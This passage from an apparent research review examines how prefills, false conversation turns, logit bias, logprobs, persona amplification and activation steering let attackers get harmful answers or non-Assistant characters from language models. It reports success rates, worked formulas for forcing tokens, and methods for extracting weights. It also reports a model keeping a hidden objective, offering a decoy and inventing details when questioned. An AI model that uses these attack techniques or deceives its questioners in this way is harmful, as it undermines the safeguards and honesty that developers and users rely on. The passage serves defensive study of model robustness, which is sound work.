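The example exaggerates the difference in one way, because a chat user can change the prompt instead of sending the same one a million times, and a different prompt may make the cooperative opening far more likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that a well-known family of jailbreaks searches automatically for text to add to the request until the model is likely to begin by agreeing. Such a search takes effort and may fail, whereas a prefill gets the same opening at once.

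### Safety training that acts on the first tokens

The toy example assumed that safety training changes only the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that this was nearly true of the models of the time. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, two small open-weight models. More than 96% of each model's replies began with the same one or two stock refusal phrases.

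The researchers then gave the same instructions to the base versions, which had no safety training. Llama's base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma's 85.4%. When the researchers began the reply with a short refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the phrase. The base models had learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to start with such a phrase.

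To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models token by token. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ P_chat(i) × log( P_chat(i) / P_base(i) ),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. They computed it at each position in a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, so the two models agreed fairly closely about how a harmful answer should continue once it had begun. When the researchers prefilled more and more tokens of those answers, the share of harmful continuations from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%.

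Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to how models are trained. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. When developers instead train a model by scoring its own replies, a model that always refuses at the start almost never writes a harmful opening, so it's almost never penalised for what it would write after one.

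### Attempts to make the training reach deeper

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training against much longer prefills. They took the prefills from a model they had trained to comply with harmful requests, whose answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. With a 500-token prefill, the ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of harmful requests, while the model with this training refused between 47% and 61% of the time.

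This is a large improvement, but the model still failed to refuse about half the time, and the protection weakened as the prefill grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. Of the commercial models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4 withstood short prefills better than most but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Their measure is crude because it looks for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, and a reply without one isn't necessarily harmful or useful.

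Later training methods have also made the second factor more resistant, but they have not closed the gap. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) orders the training examples in stages and measures how strongly the finished model suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that prefills succeeded 44.5% of the time against its method, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for earlier methods of preserving safety. That is still a high rate for an attack that needs no skill. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reviews the methods then in use and reports that most still relied too heavily on the first few tokens.

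Zhang and colleagues also found that, without retraining, they could often make a model stop and refuse partway through a harmful reply by inserting the markers that open an assistant turn. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after a 500-token prefill. In the open models, a simple classifier that read the internal states at the inserted markers could tell harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. The models had already represented the harm, but those states affected the next words only when the markers appeared.

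As a defence, this helps a company that runs the model itself. An attacker who holds the weights can leave the inserted markers out.

### Prefills against fifty open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, reports the most extensive measurement. It tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, using 23 strategies for writing the start of the model's reply, or prefill. The 179 requests mainly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each request had five variants of each strategy, or 115 prefills. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the prefills for 20 strategies, and a short program altered some of those to make the other three.

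Two other language models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. An answer counted as a success only if both judges rated it strongly helpful for the harmful purpose. Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the most successful strategy worked with at least one of its five variants. The any-strategy rate is the share on which at least one of the 115 prefills worked.

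For the comparison without prefills, the researchers sent each request 115 times and grouped the replies into 23 sets of five, so an attacker who only repeated the request had as many tries as one who prefilled. The table gives the results for some of the larger models, as percentages of the 179 requests.

| Model and place of the prefill | No prefill, best set of five | No prefill, all 115 tries | Best strategy | Any strategy |
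|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.5 | 78.2 | 90.5 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (May 2025 update), in the reasoning | 53.6 | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| GLM-4.7, in the reasoning | 15.6 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, in the reasoning | 7.8 | 8.9 | 91.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 7.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, in the reasoning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, in the reasoning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 17.3 | 25.1 |
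| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5 | 29.6 | 90.5 | 100 |

Prefilling helped attackers much more with some models than with others. Llama 3.3 70B gave a harmful answer to 78.2% of the requests when the user asked each one 115 times, so prefilling mostly saved the attacker effort. With Kimi-K2-Thinking, asking 115 times worked for only 8.9% of the requests, while prefilling worked for all of them. Kimi would look far safer than Llama in chat tests, but the two are almost equally exposed to an attacker who can write the start of a reply.

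The best-strategy rate slightly overstates the attacker's success, because the researchers picked the strategy after seeing the results. Still, the choice of opening matters a great deal. Across six large models, the most successful strategy averaged 73.7%, while the three least successful averaged below 20%. A tester who tries one stock opening and sees a refusal has learned little about the others. Large and small models in the same family were usually about equally vulnerable.

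### The more resistant reasoning models

Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer. Without prefills, each model gave a harmful answer to one of 179 requests, even after 115 tries per request. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS, the model usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused.

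That protection depended on the reasoning stage. When the researchers left the stage empty and prefilled the final answer, at least one prefill worked on every request. Leaving the stage empty without any prefill raised the rate over 115 tries from 0.6% to 29.6%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all the strategies. An attacker who wants factual instructions may not care about this loss, but it would matter to one who wants a capable character.

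Openings tailored to one model worked better than general ones. A tailored opening in GPT-OSS's reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of requests. The answers were longer, and the model's score on the mathematics problems fell by less than five points. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening succeeded on 54.8% of requests, or 83.8% when the researchers also ended the reasoning early. The low figures in the table are therefore a lower bound on what prefilling can do to these two models.

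How resistant Qwen3-Next Thinking looks also depends on the scoring rule. Its best-strategy rate was 87.7% according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other, but only 32.4% when both had to agree on the same reply. Struppek and colleagues chose the strict rule to get a conservative estimate, which makes sense when showing that an attack works. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe would need to explain why the lower figure is the right one.

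The study also compared prefilling with editing the weights to remove refusals. With five tries per request, the edited models gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests, about as many as the unedited models did when the attacker could use every prefill strategy. The edited models often gave more detailed answers, though. A judge preferred their answers about nine times in ten for the two Qwen3-Next models, but preferred the prefilled answers 86.9% of the time for GPT-OSS.

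### False earlier turns

An interface that accepts conversation history lets the caller insert whole replies that the model never gave. Like prefilling, this puts words in the assistant's turn, but the model still writes the opening of its next reply. After the false turn, the caller sends a new user message, and the software adds the markers that open a new assistant turn. In terms of the identity, the inserted turn can make a cooperative opening more likely, but it doesn't fix the probability at 1. The new markers might also bring back refusals, as they did when Zhang and colleagues inserted them in the middle of a reply.

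Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, compared the two methods by testing whether models would reveal secrets. They mainly wanted to train models to confess, but also tested prefilling as an alternative. The system prompt gave each model a hidden objective to keep confidential, such as sharing a user's location while helping them plan a trip, or getting a student's email address while tutoring them. The researchers divided each of four objectives into three details, questioned the model ten times about each completed task, and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least five of the ten attempts.

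Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details, depending on the task, when the researchers only asked. After a fabricated earlier turn in which it admitted having a secret objective, it revealed up to 71%. When they put the same admission at the start of its reply, followed by the first words of a sentence stating the objective, it revealed 100% in all four tasks. In the fabricated-turn version, a user message asked the model to complete nearly the same sentence, so the main difference was whether a user message and a new set of markers came between the admission and the answer.

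GPT-4.1 revealed nothing, either in response to the false turn or when asked directly. Li and colleagues could not prefill its replies because OpenAI's interface did not allow it. They note that prefilling may have worked so well on Claude partly because Claude was already more inclined to be honest. A model less inclined to confess might complete the prefilled sentence with a lie.

Claude sometimes did so when it had one ready. In a further test, the researchers gave the models an innocent decoy objective to mention if questioned. The share of true details that the prefilled reply brought out then fell by 40 to 48% in three of the four tasks, and Claude mentioned the decoy in nearly every trial. It often added invented details as well, so the ending a model writes to a prefilled sentence may be false.

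### Raw text and the user's turn

With text completion access, the caller sends plain text instead of chat messages, and the model continues it. If the interface accepts the chat template's markers as input, the caller can use them to write any conversation, including the system prompt, false earlier turns and the start of the model's reply.

The caller can also leave out the markers that open an assistant turn. Post-training teaches the model to speak as the Assistant after those markers, so it is less likely to do so without them. If the text looks like a page of a novel or an interview, the most likely continuation is in the voice of whoever is speaking there.

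However, raw text does not make the model behave exactly like the base model, because post-training changed its weights. In the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, for example, the Assistant's preferences still affected text outside the Assistant's turn.

That experiment used another power, sampling the user's turn. The caller ends the text with the markers that open a user message, and the model writes that message. Developers usually train the model on the assistant's words and not the user's, so the character in the user's turn is mostly the model's prediction of who would write to a chatbot. Depending on the conversation so far, that person might be a curious student or someone planning a crime.

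By the definition of reachability, characters that appear in the user's turn count if the judge scores those words. Many testers would leave them out, because a company that promises a well-behaved assistant makes no promise about how well the model imitates its customers. A test report therefore has to state which turn the judge reads. The experiments by Struppek, Li and their colleagues included neither raw text nor the user's turn, so their rates don't show how much either adds.

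### When the model notices the inserted text

Prefill tests assume that the model treats the inserted words as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using harmless preferences, such as whether the model would pick indie games or blockbusters. Harmless questions were useful because a model that rejects a prefilled threat might only be refusing the harmful content, without noticing that someone had inserted it.

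They started with 1,527 questions and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven different wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its reply, or a false earlier turn. Claude's interface did not allow prefilled reasoning, so for that test they imitated a reasoning passage in the visible reply.

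Wang and colleagues measured *detection* and *resistance*. A model detects an insertion if, when asked afterwards, it reports that someone inserted part of its earlier text. It resists if its final answer departs from the position in the inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the inserted text was reasoning, it resisted 48.6% of the time.

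The model often detected an insertion without resisting it, or resisted without detecting it. When the researchers prefilled the start of the reply, the model detected the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without detecting it in 12%. It detected at most 35% of insertions, so it both detected and resisted at most about 7%. It therefore followed the prefilled opening at least four times out of five. With false earlier turns, it resisted without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases, and detected it but went along in only 4%.

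Whether a model detects inserted text seems to depend on how unfamiliar the writing looks, while whether it resists the text seems to depend on how settled its own preference is. When another model rewrote the inserted text in its own style, Claude models detected it much more often but resisted it hardly any more. When the text argued against the model's own preference instead of for it, resistance rose sharply in all eight models tested. Four of the eight almost never detected anything, yet they still sometimes returned to their own preferences.

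Some of the detection came from flaws in the test. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it thought someone had tampered with its reasoning, it cited the unusual format in 97% of cases, mostly the visible reasoning passage that the researchers had used as a substitute. But the default question may have understated what the model could detect. When the researchers let it think before answering, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning (the average of its accuracy on tampered and untampered text) rose from 72% to 96%.

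Prefill tests are harder to interpret if the model notices the inserted text. Suppose a tester prefills the start of a malicious character's speech and the model drops the character. The model may hold firmly to its values, in which case the result would apply to other attackers too. Or it may have recognised that it didn't write the text, in which case an attacker who imitated its style better might succeed and the tester would overestimate the model's safety. In a related test, Wang and colleagues gave models a record of misbehaviour and asked them to continue. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of cases. The researchers had no genuine examples of such misbehaviour for comparison, so they couldn't tell how often the model had really recognised that the turns weren't its own.

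The error can also go the other way, because a model that goes along with text it recognises as someone else's may be finishing a story, and might not act that way in a conversation of its own. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection and resistance separately, and making prefills more realistic in important tests. They also found that a system prompt warning Claude Opus 4.5 about inserted text raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, so the same prefill can succeed or fail depending on the product the model is used in.

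### One compliant answer or a lasting character

The effect of a prefill usually lasts through a single reply. Few of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested went back to refusing once a long harmful passage was under way. The reasoning models were a partial exception. Struppek and colleagues found that several of them put almost all the harmful content in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer. The researchers reasonably counted these replies as successful attacks, since the attacker could read the instructions. But such replies are weak evidence of a character, because the model abandoned the role before it finished answering.

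The evidence suggests that the effect of a prefill weakens over later turns. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the decoy and invented details in the early turns of questioning, but often returned to honesty in the last one. The lightly trained historical characters in the experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues also usually gave up a prefilled belief when challenged. The results with the chat markers suggest that this happens because every new assistant turn begins with those markers, which tend to bring back the behaviour that post-training attached to them.

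But inserted text keeps some influence after the turn ends. When Wang and colleagues put a false preference into an earlier turn and then asked for a final answer, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted only about a third of the time. The preferences were trivial and the model answered only one more question, so the result can't show whether a malicious character would last through a long conversation. In-character replies also accumulate as the conversation goes on and act as demonstrations, but it's unclear whether their influence would outweigh that of the markers.

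An attacker can avoid the problem by prefilling every reply. Suppose the model answers in character 80% of the time with a prefilled opening and 30% of the time without one. Over 240 questions, an attacker who prefills every reply gets about 192 in-character answers, and one who prefills only the first gets about 72. If the judge requires half of the answers to be in character, only the attacker who prefills every reply has reached the character. Both attackers can prefill the same model, so anyone claiming that prefilling reaches a character has to state how often the attacker may prefill.

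It is also harder to judge from the model's own words alone whether it has taken on a character than whether it has given a harmful answer. A prefill can supply a name, a mood and a manner of speaking, and a model that finishes the paragraph in the same voice has done little more than match its style. Answers to later questions on unrelated topics are better evidence that the model has taken on the character. None of these studies collected such answers after a prefill, so their success rates measure how easily an attacker gets a compliant reply, not how often a character lasts.

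## What do token probabilities and logit bias add?

Prefilling lets an attacker write the opening of a reply. Some interfaces give finer access, to the choice of each token. Logprobs show how probable the leading candidates are, and a logit bias changes those probabilities. The published experiments with these features measure harmful answers, how closely a model follows persona instructions, or how many of a model's hidden numbers an outsider can recover. None of them follows a character through a long conversation.

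### Searching with logprobs

Token probabilities can let an attacker find a prompt that brings out a given character with far fewer queries, though they don't change which characters some prompt could bring out. Suppose one prompt makes a model open its reply in a certain character with probability one in a million, and a reworded prompt raises this to one in 100,000. An attacker who sees only the replies would have to send each prompt hundreds of thousands of times to notice the difference. If the interface returns the probability of that opening, two queries are enough. The attacker can then keep the better prompt and reword it again. Six tenfold improvements would raise the probability from one in a million to near certainty.

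Real interfaces are less helpful than this because they return only a few candidate tokens for each position. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) puts the usual maximum at 20, and Google's Gemini returned only five in the paper's tests. A token with a probability of one in a million will seldom be among those returned, so the attacker gets no guidance until the opening is already fairly likely.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that callers of OpenAI's API could once combine two options to get logprobs for text they had written themselves. This let them measure the probability the model assigned to any opening they chose. OpenAI stopped allowing the combination in 2023.

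### How a bias changes a token's probability

Let z be a token's score, and let R be the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores. At a temperature of 1, the usual formula for the token's probability becomes

p = e^z / (e^z + R).

A bias b turns e^z into e^z·e^b and leaves R alone. Dividing the top and bottom of the new fraction by e^z + R gives

p′ = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b).

A bias of 10 raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.69. Since e^10 is about 22,026, p·e^b is about 2.2026, and p′ is 2.2026 / (0.9999 + 2.2026).

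A logit bias of b multiplies a token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^b. A bias of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7 and a bias of 14 by about 1.2 million. According to OpenAI's documentation, values can range from −100 to 100. At 100 the multiplier has 44 digits, so almost any token becomes practically certain.

A large negative bias bans a token, and the other tokens then share its probability in proportion to their own. An OpenAI help page gives an example in which a model was asked to continue "Once upon a" with the word "time" banned. Instead of starting a fairy tale, it wrote "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the first line of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven*. The ban removed the most likely continuation but didn't let the caller choose its replacement. Similarly, a model that can't use its usual refusal phrase may refuse in other words.

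### Forcing an opening one token at a time

A bias applies at every position in the reply, so if the caller strongly favours one token, the model keeps repeating it. Carlini and colleagues used this effect in one of their methods. To make the model write a particular sentence, the caller has to request one token at a time, adding each to the text and changing the bias before the next request.

Suppose an opening has five tokens, each with probability 0.0001 given the ones before it. The model would produce the whole opening with probability 10^−20. With a bias of 10 on the right token at each step, each token has a probability of about 69%, and the whole opening about 16%. With a bias of 14, these rise to about 99.2% and 96%. As the bias grows, the probability of the opening approaches 1, as if it had been prefilled. If the caller removes the bias after the opening, the model continues as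 it would after a prefill, so the high success rates of prefill attacks apply here too.

This method only works if the interface will continue a partly written reply, and an interface that does so already offers prefilling. A logit bias therefore adds most where prefilling is unavailable, though it gives less control than prefilling would. The caller sets one list of biases for the whole reply, which can force the first token or make some words common and others impossible, but can't control their order. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface accepted biases for at most 300 tokens, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 for GPT-4. Favouring a few hundred words would probably affect how a character sounds more than what it values.

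### Recovering hidden scores

A bias can also serve as a measuring instrument. The token in the example above, with a probability of 0.0001, would normally be too unlikely to appear in the list of logprobs. A bias of 10 lifts it to 0.69 and so into the list. The caller then solves the bias formula for p:

p = p′ / (p′ + (1 − p′)·e^b).

Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, uses this principle to recover the logprobs of the entire vocabulary, with one call per token.

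Carlini and colleagues went further and extracted part of the model itself. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W, which has one row per token, to produce one score per token. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so all the score lists the model can produce lie in a space of only h dimensions. An outsider who collects the full lists for more than h different prompts can find h by counting how many of the lists are linearly independent. A standard decomposition of the lists then gives W, up to an h × h transformation that the outsider can't determine.

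The interface returned logprobs for only five tokens, so Carlini and colleagues added the same large bias B to four tokens at a time, which put them in the list next to the model's own top choice, r. If y is a returned logprob and z a score, then for each biased token i

z(i) − z(r) = y(i) − y(r) − B.

Going through the vocabulary four tokens at a time gave every token's score relative to the top token's. For under $20, the attack recovered the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, whose hidden dimensions (h) were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. It also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the estimated cost of recovering the full matrix of one of them was about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes.

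Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequence of learning this one layer, though they think it might strengthen other attacks. Learning the layer doesn't let an attacker bring out any new character, since the model on the company's servers doesn't change.

Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI made its change on 3 March 2024, according to the web summary of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. After that date, a bias still affected which token the software drew but no longer affected the logprobs it returned. A customer described this in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The change made the weights harder to steal, but callers could force a word just as they could before. Carlini and colleagues also proposed replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would have restricted forcing as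 well.

Even without logprobs, a caller can recover the scores using logit bias, but this takes more queries. At a temperature of zero, the software always returns the highest-scoring token. The caller can raise another token's bias until that token is returned instead, and the bias needed equals the gap between the two scores. Each query halves the range in which the gap can lie, so about 20 queries narrow a range of 100 to 0.0001. By searching for many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 with logprobs.

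*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that logit bias can reveal a constant added to every score, even though adding it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Exact arithmetic would hide this constant from any caller, but computers round, and the rounding depends on a number's size because the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two.

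In one example, one model scores a pair of tokens at 30 and 28, and another scores them at 29.875 and 27.875, so both give identical probabilities. In both models, the caller adds a bias of 2 to the first token and slightly more than 4 to the second. In the first model, both sums round to 32 because floating-point numbers are too widely spaced there to preserve the small excess, and the tie goes to the first token. In the second model, the sums fall just below 32, where the spacing is fine enough to preserve the excess, and the second token wins. The caller can therefore tell which model is responding by which token wins.

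Chen and Gong's method recovers two original scores exactly in at most 52 queries, under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and with a known range for the scores. On the popular serving programs vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, a version that also searches for the range succeeded on all 128 inputs per program and needed about 119 calls per input on average. They ran these tests on their own servers with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and say that finding out how common the leak is in deployed services would require separate measurements. A simple fix, subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias, removed every observed difference between such models. With each of 9,216 random biases, the top token was the same as without the subtraction.

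In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could tell from the logprobs of a single call alone which number format a model used for its scores. Like the hidden constant, the format is a detail of how the model computes its replies, and knowing it doesn't let an attacker make the model play any new characters.

### When logprobs become a way to write

Logprobs help an attacker steer a reply if the interface also continues text that the attacker supplies. The attacker requests one token, looks at the candidates, picks one that the model might not have drawn, adds it to the text and requests the next. If the chosen candidate has a probability of 2% at each of ten steps, the model would write that sequence by chance about once in 10^17 tries, but the attacker can produce it in ten queries.

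A caller who can give the model text to continue could write those ten tokens without seeing any probabilities, as in an ordinary prefill, but would have to know what to write. With logprobs, the caller only chooses among the model's candidate tokens, so the text can contain knowledge that the caller lacks.

*JULI* turns this into an automatic attack. A small add-on network reads the logprobs at each position and adjusts them, and the attack draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities. It needs the top five logprobs and an interface that continues the text so far. The paper's comparison of attack requirements lists the logprobs but omits text continuation.

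Wang, Hu and Wagner tested the attack on four open-weight chat models from the Llama and Qwen families with at most 8 billion parameters, two Llama models with added defences, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.19 out of 5 for harmfulness, as scored by another language model, well above those of earlier attacks. The results for the open models are less clear, because the paper's introduction gives scores above 4.2 for all four, but its results section gives 3.44 for Llama 3 8B, where the best rival scored 3.02. The paper uses more than one harmfulness score, which may explain the difference. Wang, Hu and Wagner also warn that the usual scores overrate answers that only agree to help or that contain gibberish.

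The attack works because safety training leaves harmful continuations near the top of the model's list of likely next tokens. For several of the models, more than 85% of the tokens in sample harmful answers were among the five most likely candidates at their position. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that chat models and their base models differ mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. The percentage probably overstates how much dangerous detail the list reveals, because much of any answer is common words that would rank high on any subject.

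It is also hard to tell how much the logprobs contributed. For a plain prefill, Wang, Hu and Wagner used a stock opening and tried one longer variant, which did slightly worse. Struppek and colleagues later found that prefills' success varies enormously with the opening, so a better-chosen one might have come closer to *JULI*'s scores with the same access. The *JULI* experiments graded single answers, so they don't show that the model took on a character.

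### Amplifying the effect of a system prompt

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the study that bears most directly on characters. It starts from the observation that models often play a character weakly. For example, a model told to answer as a six-year-old may still give the melting point of iron to the degree.

At each token, Dong and colleagues compute the model's scores twice, once under the system prompt that describes the character and once under a default prompt that describes a helpful assistant. They then exaggerate the difference:

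z(new) = z(character) + α × (z(character) − z(default)).

Each token's new probability is proportional to p(character)^(1+α) / p(default)^α, so with α = 0 the model responds to the character prompt as usual. Suppose a childish word has a probability of 2% under the character prompt and 0.1% under the default, while a textbook word has 90% and 99%. With α = 2, their weights are 0.02³/0.001² = 8 and 0.9³/0.99² ≈ 0.74. Ignoring other tokens, the childish word's probability rises from 2% to about 91%, because the character prompt had made it 20 times as likely as the default did.

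Dong and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models. In one test, they gave the model statements describing a persona and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the statements moved its answers on 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and attitude to risk. In another, they told the model to play a student who was either weak or strong at mathematics and counted its correct answers. The table shows results without amplification and at α = 2, the highest strength in the main experiments.

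| Model | One persona statement, α = 0 | One persona statement, α = 2 | Five persona statements, α = 0 | Weak student's accuracy, α = 0 → 2 | Strong student's accuracy, α = 0 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 88.0% → 30.0% | 91.0% → 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 91.0% → 11.0% | 92.5% → 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 94.5% → 21.5% | 95.0% → 83.0% |
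| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 43.0% → 12.5% | 83.5% → 65.5% |
| Olmo 32B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 19.0% → 10.5% | 89.0% → 81.5% |

Amplification has its largest effect on the weak student. Without it, Qwen 2.5 14B solved as many mathematics problems when playing a struggling pupil as when playing a good one. Amplification made the struggling pupil fail, but the strong student also lost 17 points, so some of that failure is damage to the model's ability and not acting. Amplification did less damage in a test of grade-level writing, where the same model's texts missed the target by 3.4 school grades without it and by only 1.8 at α = 2.

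In another test, the system prompt confined the model to one subject and told it to refuse everything else. Dong and colleagues write that the models' willingness to answer permitted questions stayed stable or rose, but their main results show it falling in all five models. At a contrast strength of α = 2, Llama's refusals of off-topic questions rose from 18% to 81%, while its acceptance of permitted ones fell from 99% to 44%. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing the opposite behaviour, an assistant that answers everything, Llama accepted 97% of permitted questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones. So the choice of contrasting prompt matters as much as the strength of the contrast. They also found that the best strength was higher for behaviour that conflicts more with being a helpful assistant.

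To use the method, an attacker must be able to set the system prompt, see the token scores under both prompts, and control how the next token is sampled. Dong and colleagues ran it only on open-weight models, where it took about twice the usual computation. In principle, logprobs can replace the raw scores, because the two differ only by a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. But a commercial interface may return only five or 20 candidate tokens for each prompt, so a token listed under one prompt may be missing under the other.

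Amplification also does nothing if the character prompt has no effect. When a token has the same probability p under both prompts, the formula gives p^(1+α)/p^α, which is p again. Amplification might therefore bring out a malicious persona in a model that leans towards it very slightly, but no strength would bring it out in a model that ignores it completely. Dong and colleagues tested children, struggling students and people with various opinions as characters played by the model, but no malicious characters, so it remains unclear how often safety training leaves a slight lean that an attacker could amplify.

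None of these studies measures how many more characters an attacker can reach with logprobs or logit bias. The closest example is the weak student. If a judge requires the student to get fewer than half of the problems right, Qwen 2.5 14B fails to play the character with the system prompt alone (91% correct) but succeeds with amplification at α = 1 (31.5%). But Dong and colleagues used the same description with and without amplification, and a better description might have worked without it. In the persona test, five statements without amplification moved every model further than one statement at α = 2. To count the characters gained, a study would have to let the attacker without access to token scores use the same number of queries to improve the prompt.

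## What does full access to the weights add?

An attacker with full access to the weights can do everything described so far. They can also alter the model's internal states while it writes and train the model further, neither of which is possible through a chat or text interface.

Some experiments with these powers measure which identity a model claims, others how strongly single answers show a trait, and others how often the model complies with harmful requests. Only a few come close to tracking one character across many unrelated questions.

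### How a steering vector works

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes for each token. To make the vector, researchers collect two sets of answers to the same questions, one in character and one in the opposite manner. They average the lists at a chosen layer over each set and take the difference:

v = m(in character) − m(opposite).

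Both sets answer the same questions, so whatever comes from the topic appears in both averages and mostly cancels out.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using system prompts to ask for a trait or its opposite. The traits included evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. They used the vectors to steer models and to detect when further training had shifted a model's character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* adapted the recipe to base models, which don't follow system prompts. The researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do in a given situation. A judge discarded any continuation that was incoherent or out of character.

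To apply the vector, the software changes the layer's list h at every token:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of the lists at that layer, and c is the strength of the push. Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token, with averages of (3, 1, 4) for cruel answers and (0, 1, 0) for kind ones. Then v is (3, 0, 4), with length 5. If μ is 50 and c is 0.1, the push also has length 5, so the software adds 3 to the first number and 4 to the third. The second doesn't change because its average was the same for cruel and kind answers.

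Steering of this kind makes a trait more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the study of base models, answers scored about 2 out of 100 for evil without steering, and vectors made from descriptions, dialogues and narratives each raised the score by 10 to 13 points on average. The spread was much wider than the average increase, so a minority of answers probably changed a great deal and most hardly at all. The researchers kept the steering weak enough for the text to stay coherent. If at least half of the answers must be in character, this result would not count as an evil character.

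Steering has one advantage over a prefill for an attacker who wants a lasting character. A prefill's influence tends to weaken in later turns, while a steering vector acts on every token of every reply for as long as the software adds it.

### Steering away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues steered their three models along the Assistant Axis, the vector that separates the default Assistant from the average of the other roles. They used the 50 roles nearest the Assistant end. The unmodified models usually still called themselves an AI when playing these roles. Each role had four system prompts and five questions about identity, such as the model's name, which made 1,000 combinations. A judge classified each answer as coming from the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical one.

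All three models identified as an AI less often as the researchers steered them further from the Assistant. Llama 3.3 70B dropped the AI identity most readily, and its new identities were human and nonhuman about equally often. Gemma 2 27B mostly used software-like names for itself, while Qwen 3 32B mostly described a human life. In the role of an economist, Qwen normally named Alibaba as its developer, but with steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

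A stronger push produced characters that the system prompt had not asked for. Llama and Gemma both shifted to mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen, told to be a debugger, described itself as a coder who prays to a god of the code. The vector on its own therefore gives an attacker little choice of character. At moderate strength it weakens the Assistant and the system prompt determines which character replaces it, but at high strength the prompt also loses much of its influence.

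A model can claim to be a character without fully taking it on, as models prompted to play historical figures did. Lu and colleagues asked their steered models only about identity in this test, so the results don't show whether the economist from São Paulo had values different from the Assistant's.

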